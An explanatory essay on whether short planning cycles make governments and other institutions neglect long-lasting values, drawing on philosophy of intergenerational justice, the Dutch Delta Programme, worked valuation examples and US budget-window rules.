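# Short planning cycles in institutions and the neglect of long-term values

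## What planning cycles, planning horizons and long-lasting values are

Governments, companies and other institutions plan in cycles. A listed company may report to its shareholders every quarter, a finance ministry draws up a budget every year, and an elected government works towards the end of its term. Much of what these institutions affect lasts far longer, including forests, languages, legal rights, public promises and the prospects of people not yet born. Political theorists, economists and ethicists use terms such as short-termism, presentism and political myopia for the possible neglect of these things.

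A regional government starting a four-year plan might be responsible for a school with an ageing roof, a woodland several centuries old and a minority language that few children now learn at home. If it put off replacing the roof, rain would get into the classrooms before the plan ended, and parents would complain. A road through the woodland would shorten commutes within the four years, but new trees would need centuries to reach the age of the felled ones. Cutting the nursery classes in the minority language would save money at once, and the effect would barely show in a census at the end of the plan because most of today's adult speakers would still be alive. But the children who missed the classes would have little of the language to pass on.

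### Cycles, horizons and reach

A planning cycle is how often an institution makes or revises its plans. For the regional government it is four years. A planning horizon is how far ahead the institution considers a plan's consequences. Manufacturers use the term too. Oracle's software documentation, *Planning Horizons*, gives a professional society's definition, which is the amount of time a plan extends into the future. It adds that the horizon must cover the combined lead times of all the low-level components. If a part takes nine months to arrive, the planner has to look at least nine months ahead, however often the schedule changes.

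The temporal reach of a value is the length of time over which it keeps its moral significance. It depends on the thing valued, not on the plan. A sound school roof matters for a few decades, a woodland for centuries, and a language for as long as there are people who might have spoken it. When a value's reach is longer than a plan's horizon, the planners leave some of that value out.

No single number of years marks the start of the long term. Roser (2015), in *How long is long term?*, observed that a one-off event may need only a couple of months' planning, while nuclear waste may require thinking tens of thousands of years ahead. Roser added that in politics the phrase often means 2030 or 2050, and sometimes just anything after the next election. Among researchers who study long-term governance, Düvel and Schmidt (2026) call a problem long-term if it will appear only or mainly after about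 20 years, while Sardo, Kuppler and Scheer (2025), in *Navigating the future*, suggest a threshold of at least one generation, or roughly 25 years. These thresholds are five to six times as long as the regional government's plan.

People's reasons to care about the future also depend on how far away it is. Roser points out that most of today's voters have a selfish interest in the middle of the century because they can expect to see it. They have only ethical reasons to care about what happens after everyone now living has died. Giving young people more political power would therefore help with the next few decades but do little for the centuries after them. Looking slightly further ahead can even make things worse for later generations, because some measures for adapting to climate change bring benefits within decades but add emissions that increase later warming.

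### A yearly cycle with a century-long horizon

An institution can plan in short cycles and still have a long planning horizon. The Dutch government runs a Delta Programme for flood protection, fresh water and adaptation to extreme weather, and a commissioner reports on it every year. According to the Delta Programme's *The approach*, the planners are preparing for the next 50 to 100 years, though they do not fix every measure that far ahead. They review the main decisions every six years. For the second review, they set out to sort choices into those they had to make immediately, those that could wait six years and those that could wait longer.

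Frequent revision helps here because the planners keep learning. Each year, experts from the Dutch weather service, the statistics office and other bodies advise the commissioner on new findings. Their warning that sea-level rise might be accelerating led the responsible minister to launch a research programme on it in 2019.

Commissioner Co Verdaas presented the second review on 7 September 2026. *Delta Program Review Highlights the Need for Additional Measures and Decisions*, a summary by the regional water board HHNK, gives the review's horizons as 2050 for the medium term and 2100 and beyond for the long term. According to DutchNews' *Netherlands must double water spending, delta commissioner warns* (2026), the review urged the government to start preparing now to replace the Maeslantkering, the storm surge barrier near Rotterdam. The full revised programme was due on 15 September, alongside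 the yearly budget.

Dutch planners have taken account of effects a century ahead, but paying for the work and building on time has proved harder. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Concerns about Freshwater* (2026) found that nearly three-quarters of the measures it examined from the programme's first freshwater phase (2015 to 2021) fell behind schedule. Measures for the main water system were three years late on average. Verdaas wants water spending to rise from about 1% of GDP to at least 2%.

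### The claim that short cycles undercount lasting values

The claim to test is that short planning cycles lead institutions to systematically undercount long-lasting values. A regional government that was merely careless would spend too little on the woodland in some plans and too much in others, and its mistakes would roughly cancel out over the decades. If the claim is right, something about the four-year plan leads the government to give the woodland and the language too low a priority each time, even if nobody in it wishes them harm.

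The claim that short planning cycles make institutions neglect long-term values holds only if short cycles shorten planning horizons and shorter horizons lead institutions to give lasting values less weight than they deserve. Dutch water planning is a counterexample to the first condition, at least on paper, so at most, short cycles tend to shorten horizons.

Short cycles could plausibly lead institutions to neglect the future. *Representing Future Generations* (Thompson, 2010) argues that democracies have a built-in bias in favour of present over future generations, which Thompson calls presentism. Those who govern hold power for a limited time before they must stand for re-election or leave. Even well-intentioned politicians, and perhaps especially them, try to make a difference before their time runs out. But the time limit is only one of the four sources of presentism Thompson identifies.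 The others are the ordinary human preference for the immediate, the principle that representatives should answer to existing citizens, and the political weight of older people. A regional government with a twenty-year plan would still be subject to all three, so evidence that a democracy neglects the future does not by itself show that short cycles are the cause.

*Longtermist Institutional Reform*, by the philosophers John and MacAskill, states that elected officials usually operate on horizons of two to five years and fail to look ahead even to the problems of the next decade. The paper cites no measurement for that range, which is very close to the length of an ordinary electoral term. If the range only restates how long politicians serve, it assumes without evidence that planning horizons are linked to electoral cycles. The paper also states that official estimates of what a law will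 cost typically cover only a few years to a decade, which is easier to check.

The evidence for political short-termism is mixed. *The Conditionality of Political Short-Termism* (Ogami, 2024) reviews 57 empirical and experimental papers on "policy investments", the political scientist Alan Jacobs's term for policies that impose costs now for larger social benefits later. The papers disagreed on whether an approaching election makes politicians less willing to adopt such policies, and Ogami found that some accounts of short-termism lacked substantive evidence. Ojanen, in *Tackling Presentist Bias*, calls the democratic bias towards the present well documented but also treats short-termism as dependent on particular conditions, which can both be true if the bias is common but not universal.

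### Lack of knowledge, lack of motivation and institutional pressure

John and MacAskill sort the causes of political short-termism into three kinds. One kind is epistemic, meaning gaps in knowledge that would mislead even an official who cared about the future as much as they should. When COVID-19 appeared, for instance, decision-makers may have assumed that its risks resembled those of the earlier diseases SARS and MERS, instead of forecasting them from the virus's own properties.

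Motivational causes come from what officials want, and they affect even well-informed officials. People who act to benefit their friends, family or community will favour their contemporaries, because they cannot be friends with people who have not been born yet.

Institutional causes are features of an official's position that take away the means to act, even if the official knows and cares enough to do so. Elections are the most widely discussed example. Politicians who want to keep their seats gain from providing benefits that voters will see soon and from hiding or deferring costs.

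The regional government might cut its nursery classes for any of these reasons. Its officials may not know how quickly a language declines once children stop learning it. They may know but not care much, perhaps because none of them speaks it. Or they may know and care a good deal, but expect auditors to judge them on the savings they made in four years. A better forecast would help in the first case but not in the last.

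These categories overlap. John and MacAskill place elections among the institutional causes, though wanting to be re-elected is a motive, and they allow that institutions can also leave officials worse informed or less concerned about the future. A short cycle could therefore cause harm by any of the three routes. Short-termism also has other causes. The political philosopher Caney, in *Political Institutions for the Future*, lists fourteen drivers. Eight are traits of human nature, including procrastination and the failure to notice slow change. Five are institutional, and only two of those directly concern how long a cycle lasts: politicians' time in office and the period over which auditors evaluate a policy.

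### When a short-term focus is harmful

In a later essay, *Democratic Reform, Intergenerational Justice and the Challenges of the Long-Term*, Caney defines "harmful short-termism" by the duties a government breaks. A focus on the near term is harmful when it leads a government to violate its responsibilities to people now alive, by failing to protect their long-term entitlements, or to generations not yet born, and a single policy can violate both.

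The earlier chapter defined the first part differently, as inefficiency, in which people avoid a burden now and end up worse off overall. For example, they might lock themselves into an energy system that will foreseeably cost more than an alternative. Only the later definition covers a government that increases the total benefit to its living citizens while failing to meet its obligations to some of them.

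The school roof falls mainly under the duty to the living, and the language mostly under duties to the unborn. Governments often cut the money for maintaining infrastructure, as Caney notes, and many of the pupils and taxpayers who will be affected by a ruined ceiling are already alive.

Plenty of short-term thinking is harmless, and Caney holds that some may even be required. If a flood closes a school, the regional government ought to find temporary classrooms before it plans for the next century. Favoring the present does not always wrong future people, either. Sufficientarian philosophers hold that each generation must make sure its successors have enough, and may then put its own interests first. Caney sets a higher standard, that later people should have a quality of life no lower than the living claim for themselves. But he doubts that people now alive must always accept considerably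 worse lives so that their successors can be better off still. Thompson sees a democratic virtue in attention to the present, because it protects citizens from zealots and revolutionaries who would sacrifice a whole generation to some distant goal.

Whether a decision counts as harmful short-termism is thus a moral judgement, which nobody can make from the length of a plan alone. Two people who agree on every fact about the woodland road could still disagree about whether building it would be harmful in Caney's sense, if they have different views of what is owed to people not yet born.

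Much also depends on whether later effort can make up for earlier neglect. Düvel and Schmidt point out that a state could let its roads and bridges decay and then repair them all at once, at great expense. Regular maintenance would be cheaper and safer, but the repair would still be possible. With climate change, they argue, postponement can make the problem impossible to solve, because some changes are irreversible and the remedies take a long time to develop. Likewise, a later government can replace the school roof at a higher price, but it cannot replace a centuries-old wood within any plan it is likely to write. Reviving a language after the last fluent speakers have died is far harder than teaching it while they are alive.

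## How values differ in how long they matter

People who call a value long-lasting may mean that its effects last a long time, that it takes a long time to build up, or that a moral claim to it stays valid for a long time. These three periods can be very different for the same value.

A car engine emits carbon dioxide in seconds, but according to What We Owe The Future's *Supplementary Materials*, the concentration in the atmosphere takes hundreds of thousands of years to return to natural levels unless people remove the gas. By contrast, patients may take twenty years to trust a hospital and then stop trusting it within a week of a scandal. A minister can sign a pension agreement in an afternoon and create a moral claim that still binds the state sixty years later.

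An effect can also last without mattering much. A concrete car park may stand for a century without giving anyone a reason to care about it, so durability alone does not determine a value's temporal reach. The table compares five kinds of value on all three lengths.

| Kind | Examples | How long the effect lasts | How long it takes to build up | How long the claim stays valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
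| Momentary | Relief of pain | Hours or days | Minutes | While the pain lasts |
| Recurring | School meals | About a day per meal, with some later effects on health | A day | As long as there are pupils to feed |
| Slow to build | Trust, skills | Decades, with upkeep | Years or decades | As long as people depend on them |
| Irreplaceable | Species, languages, old buildings | As long as they survive, while their loss is permanent | Centuries or more | Disputed, possibly without limit |
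| Claims from the past | Promises, treaties, redress for seized land | Until someone honours or settles them | Sometimes a single day | Disputed: until met, or until circumstances change |

Momentary values can still be important. A child with a broken arm needs a doctor this afternoon, and no benefit in 2090 makes up for leaving her in pain. School meals suit a yearly budget fairly well, because most of the costs and benefits fall in the same year. Short plans are more likely to go wrong with the last three kinds, where much of the value built up before the plan began or will arrive after it ends. The same thing can belong to several kinds. The regional government's minority language, for example, is irreplaceable, its teachers' skills took years to build, and the state may have signed a treaty to protect it.

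### Significance, persistence and contingency

*The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework* (MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder, 2022) offers a way to compare brief goods with lasting ones. Significance is the average value a thing contributes per unit of time. Persistence is how long it lasts. Contingency is the share of that time in which the thing would not have existed without the decision in question.

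The online essay *Visualizations of the significance persistence contingency* illustrates significance and persistence with the city of Oslo. Flu vaccines and snow sculptures both matter for one winter, but the vaccines matter more, so they have greater significance. Stone sculptures might be less pretty than snow ones but would persist much longer.

The formula is:

ΔV = Sig × Per × Con

Here ΔV is the value the decision adds. If T is the total time the thing lasts once the decision is made, and ΔT is the part of T that the decision adds, then Sig = ΔV/ΔT, Per = T and Con = ΔT/T. Multiplying the three cancels T and ΔT and leaves ΔV, so the formula is true by definition. It helps only because three rough estimates may be easier to make than one.

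In the paper's example, a feature of the world would contribute 1, 2, 4 and 8 units of value in four successive periods. It would be present in the second and third periods anyway, and a decision adds the first and fourth. Persistence is then 4, contingency is 1/2, and significance is 4.5, the average of 1 and 8. Their product is 9, which equals the total value of the two added periods.

Suppose the regional government can afford either a two-year fuel grant for households or the nursery classes in the minority language. The grant is worth 100 units a year, and nobody else would pay it. The language is worth 5 units a year. People would speak it for another 40 years without the classes and another 120 years with them.

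| Option | Significance | Persistence | Contingency | Value added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel grant | 100 a year | 2 years | 1 | 200 |
| Nursery classes | 5 a year | 120 years | 2/3 | 400 |

The classes add twice as much value in total, even though the grant is worth twenty times as much as the language in any one year. All of the classes' added value comes after the fortieth year, so a four-year budget would show none of it. This comparison applies no discount rate, so a year of the language in 2100 counts as much as a year now.

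The result depends heavily on contingency. If a charity would otherwise revive the classes and keep the language going for 110 years, the government's decision adds only ten years, worth 50 units, and the grant is better. The result also depends on the odds, and for uncertain cases MacAskill and colleagues use expected value and expected duration. If the classes have a one-in-four chance of securing the extra 80 years, they add 20 expected years, worth 100 units. They would need a better than even chance to beat the grant.

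In *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future*, a review of MacAskill's book on the long-term future, Plant (2023) doubts that any of the book's historical examples convincingly meets all three criteria. The main example is the abolition of slavery, which might have come much later, or not at all, without the early abolitionists. Plant suspects that others would have had the same ideas within decades, and argues that even if the abolitionists brought the end of slavery forward by 300 years, that is a short time for a book with a million-year view. This is a serious problem for anyone hoping to influence the next million years, but for a government with a four-year plan, even a 30-year difference would be very large.

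A harder problem is that the formula requires every value to be measured on a single scale. MacAskill and colleagues accept that it may often be hard to find features whose values can simply be added together. The formula also does not explain why a language or a woodland should be worth anything after everyone who made the decision has died.

### Why people care about a future they will not see

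In *The Afterlife*, Scheffler (2012) asked his audience to imagine that they would live out their normal lives, but that an asteroid would destroy the earth thirty days after they died. He thought few people would be indifferent to this, and that many of their projects would come to seem less worthwhile. His main example is cancer research, which would seem less worthwhile because a cure may be a long way off and most of its benefits would go to many people over a long time.

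The asteroid would also kill the people they love, which might explain the whole reaction. Scheffler therefore turned to a second case, from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which humanity has become infertile but nobody dies early. He found it plausible that apathy and despair would spread, and he used the name "afterlife conjecture" for the assumption that people would lose confidence in the value of many activities.

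The conjecture implies that, in some respects, the birth of strangers matters more to people than their own survival. Everybody now alive will die in the not too distant future, and people don't see this as a catastrophe, but according to the conjecture they would see universal infertility as one. Scheffler considered the selfish explanation, that the last generation would have nobody to look after it in old age. He replied that the prospect would still be catastrophic even if robots could provide the care.

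If Scheffler is right, Roser's view that we have only ethical reasons to care about what happens after everyone alive today has died is too simple. A cancer researcher, for example, has a stake in whether there will be patients in 2120, because her work this year makes less sense if there won't be.

Scheffler separated three claims about this dependence. The attitudinal claim is that things matter to people only while they are confident that humanity will survive. The evaluative claim is that these things are valuable only if humanity actually survives, and the justificatory claim is that people have good reason to care about them only if it does. His thought experiments directly support only the first claim, because people in the infertile world might be mistaken to lose heart.

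Timmerman, in *Doomsday Needn't Be So Bad*, argues that people's projects would often still be worth valuing if there were no future generations. He imagines an artist carving an ice sculpture for a one-night exhibition. It will melt by dawn, and no one will photograph it or discuss it afterwards. While carving, she learns that humanity is infertile. The guests will enjoy the sculpture just as much, so Timmerman sees no good reason for her to value the work less. He adds that most people's careers and hobbies mainly serve people who already exist, and that other meaningful projects could make up for the ones they would lose. He agrees that cancer research would lose much of its point.

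Scheffler himself allowed for exceptions, such as relief from severe pain, which would matter as much as ever in an infertile world. This is consistent with its place in the first row of the table. Together, the two philosophers' arguments support a narrower, quite secure claim that some projects get most of their value from later people and many others do not. Scheffler's cases also involve the end of humanity, whereas a government that cuts down a wood does not end humanity. His cases are therefore better evidence that people want successors than of how much the living should give up for them.

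His remarks on tradition apply more directly to ordinary policy. He argued that valuing something nearly always includes wanting it to survive, and that people join traditions partly because traditions can preserve things for longer than one person can. The parents who send their children to the minority-language nursery are taking part in such a tradition.

The philosopher Janna Thompson calls such concerns lifetime-transcending interests. The University of Notre Dame's guide to her essay on duties between generations, *Identity and Obligation in a Transgenerational Polity*, lists them among the essay's key concepts. People want their successors to keep the promises they have made and to look after what they cherish. Thompson argues that anyone who makes such demands on later citizens must accept similar demands from earlier ones. A state that expects future governments to repay its bonds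 cannot consistently disown a treaty on the grounds that all the signatories are dead. The argument covers only morally legitimate demands, since nobody has a duty to carry on an ancestor's feud, and people will disagree about which demands are legitimate.

### Existing things and their replacements

In *Rescuing conservatism*, Cohen (2011) defends a bias towards keeping valuable things even when something of greater value could replace them. If only the total amount of value mattered, a government could justify felling an old wood by planting a bigger one with more species, but Cohen's bias counts against doing so. His conservatism is about existing value and does not require support for conservative party politics.

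A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, *Finding Oneself in the Other*, identifies three grounds for this bias. A thing can have personal value because of its relationship to particular people, as the wood does for someone who learned to walk there. It can also have particular value, the value of being the very thing it is. Finally, people should accept some things as given rather than treat them as material to reshape. The bias is not absolute, so a hospital might still justify felling the trees.

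Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, points out that someone who judges acts purely by their results can explain many of Cohen's cases by counting historical significance as a source of value. A new plantation has no four-hundred-year history, so it may not be the more valuable wood. Sass grants that people may still feel a stronger reason to preserve some historic things than to create more value of the same kind.

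The two explanations often lead to the same advice for planners, which is to stop treating a replacement as equal just because it has the same area or number of trees. They differ when the replacement would be better even after accounting for its lack of history. Cohen's bias also has a long-term drawback. Builders often had to clear something valuable to make room for the cathedrals and parks that people now want to keep, and a strict enough bias would have stopped them.

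The economist John Krutilla, of the research institute Resources for the Future, reached a related idea in "Conservation Reconsidered" (1967). Conservation economists had traditionally worried about running out of natural resources. Krutilla suggested that advances in technology might have made that worry outdated, and that the central problem was now to provide unspoiled natural environments for present and future people. The institute's *Conservation Reconsidered Turns 50* (2017) reports that most economists remember the paper for its list of reasons to value the environment, which include using it and simply enjoying the existence of a unique landscape.

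Economists use the term existence value for what a person would give up so that a wilderness or species continues to exist, even if they never expect to see it. Bequest value is what they would give up to pass it on. In this sense, wanting to leave a river undammed is an economic preference, just as wanting electricity is.

*How Much Is God Worth?*, published by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, an advocacy think tank, reports that by the 1980s economists were using existence value to estimate the benefits of government actions and the damages that companies owed for environmental harm. It also reports that a panel of leading economists, convened by a US government agency in 1993, cautiously endorsed the concept but warned that users must take great care to prevent misuse. The caution is understandable, because knowing that a species exists has no market price and economists often have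 to ask people what they would pay for it.

Existence and bequest values allow an appraisal to count lasting things, but they reflect only the wishes of people alive today. If most of the region's taxpayers would pay nothing to keep the minority language, a survey will record a bequest value close to zero, however much their great-grandchildren might have wanted to speak it. Cohen's particular value does not depend on a survey, but it is much harder to include in a budget.

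### Whether old claims fade

Promises and treaties can also matter long after they are made, and philosophers disagree about when they stop mattering. The best-known argument that old claims can lapse is the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron's supersession thesis. *Settlement, Return, and the Supersession Thesis* restates his view that changed circumstances can supersede a historic injustice, so that an arrangement that was unjust when it began may later match what justice requires. Waldron developed the thesis for land that European settlers took from indigenous peoples in countries such as Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States.

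Suppose that a century ago the region seized a valley from the villages that spoke the minority language and built a reservoir there. A large city now gets all its water from the reservoir. Draining it and returning the valley would have been right in the first few years. Doing so now would leave the city's residents without water, and most of them had no part in the seizure. On Waldron's view, justice may now require that the city keep access to the water.

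Sanderson's critical paper *Against Supersession* (2011) attributes two arguments to Waldron besides the thesis. The first is that nobody can verify what would have happened without the injustice, so nobody knows what position the injured people should now be in. The second is that entitlements fade over time. Loewe, in *Compensation and Overcoming of Historical Injustice*, thinks Waldron's case would be stronger if it gave more weight to legitimate expectations. The state has encouraged the city's residents to plan their lives around the reservoir, and it cannot ignore that when it corrects the original wrong.

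*Supersession, Reparations, and Restitution* replies that a change in circumstances may rule out restitution, which means giving back the thing itself, but not reparation, which means repairing the wrong. The villagers may have lost their right to an empty valley but still have a right to money, an apology or a share in running the waterworks. Waldron has since moved towards this position, limiting supersession to restitution and accepting that claims to compensation for the original injustice remain.

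How well a claim survives also depends on its basis. *Supersession-Proof Reparations* distinguishes claims based on an injury from claims based on having been wronged. Later events can heal an injury or change how much it matters, but they cannot change the fact that the government seized the valley. Other critics object that the thesis treats colonial injustice as finished. If the region still excludes the villagers from decisions about the valley, part of the wrong is still happening, so that part has not had time to fade.

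Supersession would give governments with short terms a reason to delay. Each government could leave the villagers' claim to the next one while the city grew and came to depend more on the reservoir, until returning the valley was no longer just. Under Waldron's thesis, time alone does not end a claim, but delay gives circumstances time to change. Governments gain less by waiting if the villagers' right to reparation survives that change.

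### Successors with different values

One objection to saving things for future people is that they may not want them. The region's inhabitants in 2150 might value commuting over woodland and have no interest in the old language. According to *Visualizations of the significance persistence contingency*, MacAskill's book uses the charity Scotscare as an example of good intentions outliving their purpose. When it was founded, Scots in London were poor and faced discrimination. Neither is true now, but the charity still supports them long after its founders' deaths and cannot easily switch to a cause the founders might now prefer.

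The objection is weaker when people alive today help cause later generations' indifference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* describes a permanent imbalance of power, in which the present generation shapes the desires and circumstances of later ones. If the government closes the nursery, few people in 2150 will miss the language, because nobody will have taught it to them. The government cannot fairly cite that indifference as a reason to close it.

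Later people will need clean water and a tolerable climate whatever they come to believe, and they will be better able to act on their own values if they still have a choice. For example, if the wood is still standing in 2150, they can keep it or cut it down. This is a reason to leave later people options rather than dictate how they use what they inherit. Scotscare's founders might have done better to let later trustees revise the charity's purpose.

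Scheffler did not think that caring about future people requires them to agree with the living. He wrote that most people hope later generations will share their most important values, but also want humanity to survive even though they know its values will change, sometimes in ways they would not welcome. Altshuler, in *The Significance of Future Generations*, finds in his argument a blueprint for embracing a changing future. But this reply works better for the survival of humanity than for the survival of the language, because someone who wants the language to survive does need some later people to care about it.

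### Policies that change who will exist

The non-identity problem arises because a road through the woodland changes where people work, whom they meet and when they have children. A child conceived a month later would have been a different child. After several generations, the region's inhabitants may be almost entirely different people from those who would have lived there without the road.

Suppose the people born because of the road are somewhat worse off than the people who would have been born without it, but still have lives worth living. None of them can say the road made their life worse, because without it they would not have been born. Plant describes a policy under which Angela never exists and Bob does. It is not better for Angela never to exist, and on the usual view existing does not benefit Bob, so the policy has improved nobody's life. Plant concludes that MacAskill's premise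 that we can make future people's lives go better seems false as it stands.

MacAskill's answer is, in effect, the Total View, which holds that an outcome is better the more total wellbeing it contains. If Bob would be happier than Angela, the world is better with Bob in it, though it is not better for him. The view implies what philosophers call the repugnant conclusion, that a vast population whose lives are barely worth living could be better than a smaller one whose lives are excellent. MacAskill and 28 other philosophers signed a statement that this implication is not a decisive reason to reject a view, but Plant notes that many still find the Total View unacceptable. Some prefer the intuition of neutrality, that making people happier is good but creating more happy people is neither good nor bad.

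A different reply, which avoids adding up wellbeing, is that people alive now wrong future people by leaving them below a certain standard, whoever those people turn out to be. Caney's standard for the quality of life owed to later people can serve this purpose. A government that left toxic waste under a housing estate would violate it even if the waste had also affected who was born there. But this reply does not explain what is wrong with leaving people worse off than others would have been, so long as they stay above the standard.

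The non-identity problem does not apply to the children now in the nursery, who already exist and will be alive for most of this century. It also does not undermine Cohen's reasons for keeping the wood, because those reasons do not depend on whether felling the trees would make any particular person worse off.

It does apply to redress. The seizure of the valley affected which villagers met and had children, so most of their descendants today would not exist if it had never happened. They therefore cannot ask the government to restore them to the position they would otherwise have been in. But they may have inherited a claim that their great-grandparents held and the government never paid. And if the wronged party was a people or a tribe that signed a treaty, it still exists, whoever its members now are.

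## What a plan leaves out when its window ends

A planning window is the fixed span of years whose costs and benefits an institution enters in a budget or an appraisal. It can be much shorter than the planning horizon. Officials in the regional government may know that the woodland will matter in 2150, but if their budget covers four years, nothing that happens in year five changes the total.

### How much of a value falls inside the window

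Some benefits fade quickly and others slowly. One way to describe the speed is the half-life, the time a thing takes to lose half its yearly value. If the yearly value starts at v and has a half-life of h years, then after t years it has fallen to v × 2^(−t/h). The share of the total, over all future time, that falls within the first T years is:

share counted = 1 − 2^(−T/h)

The starting value v cancels out, so the share depends only on the length of the window and how fast the value declines. The share is the same for an important thing as for a trivial one that declines at the same rate.

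| Half-life of the value | Four-year window | Ten-year window | Thirty-year window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 75% | 97% | Nearly 100% |
| 10 years | 24% | 50% | 88% |
| 50 years | 5.4% | 13% | 34% |
| 200 years | 1.4% | 3.4% | 10% |

A planning window has to be as long as a value's half-life to cover half of that value. If the half-life is fifty years, the window would have to run for about 166 years to cover 90%.

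These differences can reverse a ranking. For example, the regional government might have to choose between a tourism campaign worth 100 units in total, with a half-life of two years, and a flood bank worth 1,000 units, with a half-life of fifty. In a four-year budget, the campaign scores 75 and the flood bank 54. The flood bank's total value would need to be about fourteen times the campaign's to match the campaign's score.

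The formula overstates how much value a short window captures because it assumes that value is highest today and declines from there. A newly planted wood gains value for decades, and a four-year window misses all the value the nursery classes add.

A plan also leaves out harms that occur after its window ends. If a government buries waste that will leak in thirty years, a ten-year appraisal leaves out the leak and makes burial look cheap. A short window therefore favours policies whose benefits come early and whose harms come late, and disfavours policies with the opposite timing.

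### Terminal value

Planners with a short window can still account for what comes after it by including a terminal value, the worth they assign to what the plan leaves behind when its window ends. Similarly, a chess player who can see four moves ahead accounts for the rest of the game by judging the position those moves would leave her in.

Dynamic programming, a branch of mathematics that Richard Bellman developed in the 1950s, gives the exact condition for this to work. Let V(s) be the total value of everything that can follow from a state of affairs s, if people choose well from then on. Let β be the value today of one unit received a year from now. Then, for a window of T years:

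V(state now) = the highest achievable sum of [value inside the window + β^T × V(state at the end)]

The equation holds for a window of any length. Planners who work one year at a time but correctly value what each year leaves behind will make the same choices as planners who calculate centuries ahead. On this account, planners neglect the long term because they set this terminal value at zero or too low.

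A terminal value above zero can distort a comparison between plans as much as a value of zero does. A government compares two plans by subtracting one total from the other, so their terminal values affect the result only if they differ. If an appraisal valued the region's buildings at 500 units in year four whether or not anyone had maintained them, the 500 would cancel out and skipping the repairs would still look like a pure saving.

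The right number is hard to find. A government can look up the resale price of a four-year-old van, but a centuries-old wood has no such price. Estimates can come from surveys of existence and bequest value or from natural capital accounts, which record forests and rivers as assets.

The right number also depends on what later governments will do, and the equation assumes they will choose well. Four years of nursery classes achieve much less if the next government is sure to close them. A government that expects this may close the classes itself, which would be reasonable if its expectation were correct.

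### The school roof

The school roof shows the arithmetic. Repairs cost 1 unit at the end of each of the next four years. Without them, the government will have to replace the roof in year eight for 10 units. At a discount rate of 3.5% a year (the choice of rate is a dispute of its own), the two present values are:

repairs: 1/1.035 + 1/1.035² + 1/1.035³ + 1/1.035⁴ = 3.67

replacement: 10/1.035⁸ = 7.59

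Repairing the roof saves the government 3.92 units. But a four-year budget leaves out the cost of replacing the roof, so the repairs appear to cost 3.67 units and skipping them appears to cost nothing. A seven-year budget would also wrongly favor skipping the repairs, while an eight-year budget would favor making them.

A terminal value corrects the four-year budget without lengthening it. At the end of year four, the 10-unit bill for neglecting the roof is still four years away, so its value at the end of year four is 8.71 units. If the planners count a sound roof as worth 8.71 units more than a neglected one at that point, and discount the difference back to today, they get 7.59 again. A rough estimate is enough, because any figure above 4.21, which is less than half the true one, leads them to repair the roof.

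Sometimes skipping repairs is the right decision. If the only benefit of four years of repairs were to postpone the replacement, they would have to postpone it by about twenty years to be worth the money, ignoring later replacements. It also makes little sense to mend the roof of a school that is about to close.

The missing cost, the full 10 units, will fall within the government's next four-year plan. But the government won't write that plan until the start of year five, when it will be too late for the cheap repairs.

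### How long a window should be

Terminal values are hard to estimate, and the obvious alternative is a longer window. In *Budget Windows, Sunsets, and Fiscal Control* (2004), the economist Alan Auerbach argued that a window can be too long as well as too short, and looked for the best length in between.

A planning window that is too short lets a government push costs past its end. With a five-year window, for instance, a promise to raise pensions from year six appears to cost nothing.

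A budget window that is too long includes years over which today's legislators have little control. Suppose a government cuts taxes by 10 units this year and passes a law to raise them by 12 units in year fifteen. With a twenty-year window and no discounting, the package appears to improve the budget by 2 units. But the legislators of year fifteen can repeal the tax rise before anyone pays it. If they let it stand, the government will have received credit for shifting costs onto later taxpayers. Auerbach argues that a budget rule exists partly to protect those taxpayers.

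Auerbach's problem does not arise in the same way for the roof, because rain will rot the timbers whatever a future government decides. A tax rise planned for later happens only if the government of the day enacts or keeps it, so a long window is safer for physical consequences than for promises. A planner could count the year-eight roof in full and weight the year-fifteen tax rise by the chance that it will be collected.

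### Sunset clauses and the American ten-year window

The US Congress has tried budget windows of several lengths. Auerbach (2008) recounts in *Federal Budget Rules* that a 1985 law set deficit targets for one year at a time. The budget expert Robert Reischauer estimated that about half of the deficit reduction achieved under the law came from one-time savings, including asset sales. Selling a building helps this year's budget even if the government must then rent an office for the next thirty years. In 1990 Congress introduced a five-year window, partly to limit such shifts in timing, and in 1993 the Senate adopted a ten-year rule.

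Longer windows could still leave out later losses. In 1997 Congress created the Roth IRA, a retirement account. Savers with the older kind of account deducted their contributions from taxable income and paid tax on withdrawals. Roth savers got no deduction but paid no tax on the returns, so the government's losses came decades later. Congress also offered tax incentives to switch, and those who did paid tax on their old savings early. According to Auerbach, official estimates showed the change raising revenue within the window, although it permanently reduced the present value of government revenue.

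A ten-year window can also make a sound reform look reckless. In *How a Longer Budget Window Helps and Doesn’t*, Pomerleau examined a proposal to let companies deduct investments immediately but end their deduction for interest payments. The Tax Foundation, the research group where Pomerleau worked, estimated that the proposal would lose about $1 trillion in revenue in the first decade and raise nearly $1 trillion in the second.

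The window has had its clearest effect on sunset clauses, which make all or part of a law expire on a set date. Under the Senate's Byrd rule, senators can object to certain bills that would increase the deficit after the window ends, and overruling an objection takes 60 of the 100 votes. Supporters of President George W. Bush's 2001 tax cuts might not have found 60 votes, so they wrote the cuts to expire when the window ended. The federal estate tax was to disappear in 2010 and return in 2011 at its old level.

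In 2003 the president and congressional leaders agreed to limit a further tax cut to $350 billion over ten years, adding up the yearly revenue losses without discounting. The limit allowed a cut of $35 billion a year for the whole decade or $70 billion a year for five years. Congress chose a larger cut that expired roughly halfway through the ten-year window. Auerbach sees this as evidence that even weak budget rules affect how laws are designed. He is much more tentative about whether American budget rules have reduced deficits, because wars, recessions and changes of party also affected spending and revenue.

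Expiry dates have been poor predictions of what Congress would do. For example, Congress later made most of the Bush tax cuts permanent. In a 2004 paper, Auerbach argues that a well-designed budget window would remove the incentive to use sunset clauses to get around budget limits, so that people could trust the dates.

Some legal scholars have defended temporary laws as more honest about cost than permanent ones. A permanent law can cost money forever, but when legislators vote on it, they see only the cost within the budget window. If a law expires, they have to consider its cost again each time they renew it. Kysar, in *Lasting Legislation*, calls this theory flawed, partly because the baseline officials use to measure the cost can shift.

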